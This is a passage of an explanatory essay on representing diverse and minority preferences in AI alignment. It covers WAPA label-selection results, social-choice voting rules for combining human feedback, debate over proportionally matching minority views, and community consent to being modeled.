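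The utility formula also favors collecting answers that may mean little. When the AI and the three models all predict 50–50, the expected error is 0.25, which is higher than in many cases where the AI has a clear prediction. The person may have a firm preference that the models can't predict, or may be choosing more or less at random, but the formula treats the recorded answer as perfect in both cases.

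### Results before and after training

The main experiments used four regional collections from a dataset called Roleplay. The people in it are invented, and a language model produced their preferences. The "human labels" in these experiments are therefore the dataset's own labels, and WAPA had access to them only for the comparisons it selected. The target group was a random tenth of the people in each collection.

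The table gives average utilities, multiplied by 100, for the African collection:

| Which comparisons get true labels | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 20%, at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| 20%, by WAPA, equal weights and ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 20%, by WAPA, target weight doubled and ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| 20%, with the same priorities and every true label known in advance | 96.7 | 95.1 | 99.6 |

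Some of the improvement is automatic. True labels count as perfect, so labeling a random fifth of the data removes about a fifth of the error. WAPA removed more than twice as much, but the last row shows that better estimates of the AI's errors could still help a lot.

Doubling the target group's weight while keeping ρ at 1 raised the group's utility by 9 to 10 points across the four collections, but lowered both average utility and the utility of the worst-served tenth. Over a third of the budget went to the target group. In the African collection, a third of the budget would cover nearly three quarters of all the comparisons for the group's seven members. Keeping the doubled weight but setting ρ to −5 raised the worst-served tenth's utility by 1.2 to 1.5 points and lowered the target group's.

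With equal weights, changing ρ from 1 to −5 changed the score of the worst-served tenth by less than 0.3 points. One reason may be that people in these collections were already served about equally well. At ρ = −5, gains for someone in the worst tenth, at 0.77, count only 1.26 times as much as gains for someone at the average of 0.82.

The curvature can have a larger effect on OpinionQA. Ding and colleagues tested only the selection step on it, using real respondents from four US regions and questions with three to five options. Before any labels were collected, average utility was about 0.43 and the worst tenth was at about 0.24, so a gain at the worst tenth's level counts 3.9 times as much as the same gain at the average. Switching to ρ = −5 and doubling the target weight raised the worst tenth by 0.9 to 3.3 points in the four regions, even though the target group took a larger share of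 the labels. The same switch lowered the worst tenth in three of the four Roleplay collections.

Prioritizing the people who are worst served at the start doesn't necessarily help whoever is worst served afterward. In another test on Roleplay, the researchers targeted the tenth of people with the lowest estimated utility at the start. Doubling this group's weight and setting ρ to −5 raised its utility by 3.3 to 3.8 points, but the utility of the lowest tenth afterward was 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than under equal weights and ρ = 1.

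The researchers then trained a small Qwen model on the data and tested it on new comparisons. Using all true labels instead of AI labels raised average utility by 1.4 to 1.9 points. Training with 20% true labels chosen by WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of that gap, while the same number chosen at random recovered about 40%. The gap was small. For people in the North American training data, the model predicted 75.0% of new choices correctly with only AI labels, 77.1% with WAPA and 77.6% with all true labels. With a larger Llama model, the utility gap was over 6 points and WAPA recovered only 28% to 33% of it, though this was still a larger gain in points than Qwen's.

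The priorities had a large effect during selection but almost none after training. The researchers compared four settings of weight and curvature on two collections, and no utility measure for people in the training data differed by more than 0.13 points between settings. At ρ = 1, doubling the target group's weight made predictions for its members slightly worse. The researchers used one random seed, so differences this small could be chance. The target group was also chosen at random, so its members had no reason to share preferences. Extra labels from a real community might teach a model more about its members. So far, the evidence supports using WAPA to choose useful labels, but it gives little reason to expect that a developer can steer a finished model toward a group by collecting more of that group's labels.

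### Choosing a voting rule openly

The usual method of combining labels in training amounts to a voting rule that few developers chose deliberately. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited data and flexibility ranks responses exactly as the Borda count would. This rule scores each response by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative, so it favors broadly acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others hate. If the developer first reduces the ratings to majority votes, the model instead ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win.

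The rule can decide the result. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff drops C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the method discards the narrowest win, A's over B, and B comes first. Each option wins under a reasonable rule, so which one the raters "preferred" depends on the rule used.

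Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule for combining feedback explicitly. Developers could have a jury rank the responses to each prompt, then combine the rankings with a published rule before training. Or they could train a model to predict each rater's scores from the rater's characteristics, use it to simulate a representative population, and combine the simulated scores. They could then decide whose views should count separately from who happened to give feedback. For choosing the raters, Conitzer and colleagues point to methods used for citizens' assemblies, to elected representatives, and to letting people delegate their vote.

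Raters who know the rule for combining scores may try to exploit it. Suppose one rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating would make the average 5, but a rating of 0 would lower it to 4, closer to the first rater's view. The median removes this incentive because it is 6 either way. Rules can also be sensitive to near-copies of an answer. Under the Borda count, several paraphrases of one answer can change the scores of the others, and language models produce paraphrases easily.

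Some rules need more information than developers usually collect. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities ranks the first higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A developer can't tell these two kinds of response apart from one comparison per person because, as in the earlier 70–30 example, very different populations can produce the same votes. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough, so asking each rater one more question could help more than recruiting more raters.

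Using social choice theory doesn't guarantee that minority views are represented. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model toward the mix of responses that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes. It has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare when everyone gets the same mix and each rater makes one comparison. But if 70% of raters prefer a secular reply to a religious one, the method trains the model to give the secular reply every time.

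### How far a model should match minority views

People can accept all these results and still disagree about what a model should do with a minority's views once it has learned them.

The first argument for proportional matching is that it treats people equally. If 30% of people want a religious reply, giving one 30% of the time counts each of them as much as anyone else, and no company has to decide which side is right. Anyone with a good poll can check the result. Ordinary preference training can nearly eliminate the same view from a model's replies, so choosing not to match proportions isn't neutral. Conitzer and colleagues add that any single answer to a controversial question leaves out relevant considerations, so always giving the same one may be unfair.

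But matching the proportions of opinion across millions of conversations may do little for an individual user. In the 100-person example, a model that gave the minority's answer to people picked at random was right about fewer of them than one that always gave the majority's answer. Proportional matching therefore makes more sense for a model that simulates a population than for one that advises individuals. Wu and Bodhwani similarly point out that predicting each user well doesn't show that a system represents a population's disagreements, nor does matching the population show that any user gets a suitable reply.

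Requiring equal accuracy for each person protects people whose views differ from both the population average and their group's average. A wrong prediction harms a dissenter whether or not other dissenters share their religion or age bracket, and they may have no organization to complain on their behalf. But some people answer less consistently than others, so a system can be equally accurate for everyone only by being less accurate than it could be for the most consistent people. It would be fairer to bring the accuracy for each person equally close to the limit set by their own consistency, but the developer would have to ask people the same questions twice to measure those limits.

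Others argue that some views should get no share of a model's answers, however many people hold them. An assistant should not tell users that a false claim about vaccines is true in proportion to how many people believe it. It also should not recommend taking away a group's right to vote in one conversation out of ten because 10% of people support doing so. The people harmed by such answers may never have used the system or rated a response. Conitzer and colleagues suggest one way to build in such limits, by treating ethical principles as voters that rank the possible answers.

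However, whoever sets the limits gains a great deal of power over minorities. A rule against "extreme" answers could easily remove lawful religious or political views that most raters find strange, and the people who hold those views are the least able to outvote the rule. A developer can reduce this conflict by separating what a model recommends from what it reports. A model that predicts a poll should include the 10% who would restrict voting rights, because leaving them out would mislead users about the public. An assistant can describe the same people accurately without adopting their view. Developers still have to decide which recommendations to exclude, but they don't need to remove a model's information about a view to stop the model from promoting it.

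Communities that disagree deeply could also have separate models. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a dinner party that splits between two restaurants so that nobody has to eat somewhere they dislike. But they warn that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily and conflict with one another, and that a national government may need a single system for everyone.

### Consent to being modeled

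Some people may not want AI to model them more accurately, though all of these positions assume that it would be good for them. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many of the people whose writing trains these models never consented and don't know about it. A community that has faced surveillance or persecution has good reason to worry about a system that can estimate what its members think, especially one that can identify dissenters among them.

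Individual consent offers limited protection because imputation can predict a person's answers from those of similar people. A survey's results may therefore include predicted answers for someone who declined to take it. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that people who gave few ratings were predicted about as well as others, so giving fewer ratings may not keep a person's views private. The best argument for letting a community refuse as a group is that its members' privacy depends partly on one another's choices.

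But communities rarely agree on whether to refuse. If leaders opt out for everyone, members who want an assistant that understands them lose it, and the leaders may be the people dissenters most need protection from. Even when a community refuses, the training text still includes what outsiders have written about it, which may well be less accurate than what its members would have said.

The methods for protecting minorities worsen this tension. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm requires each user's group memberships, and WAPA requires a profile of each person. WAPA offers no way to opt out, so even if a developer bought no labels from someone who objected, the AI would still predict that person's preferences from the profile, and those predictions would go into the training data. To respect the objection, the developer would have to delete the profile and all its comparisons, and have the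 AI refuse requests to answer as that person or community. Community members could still choose to tell an assistant their views in their own conversations.
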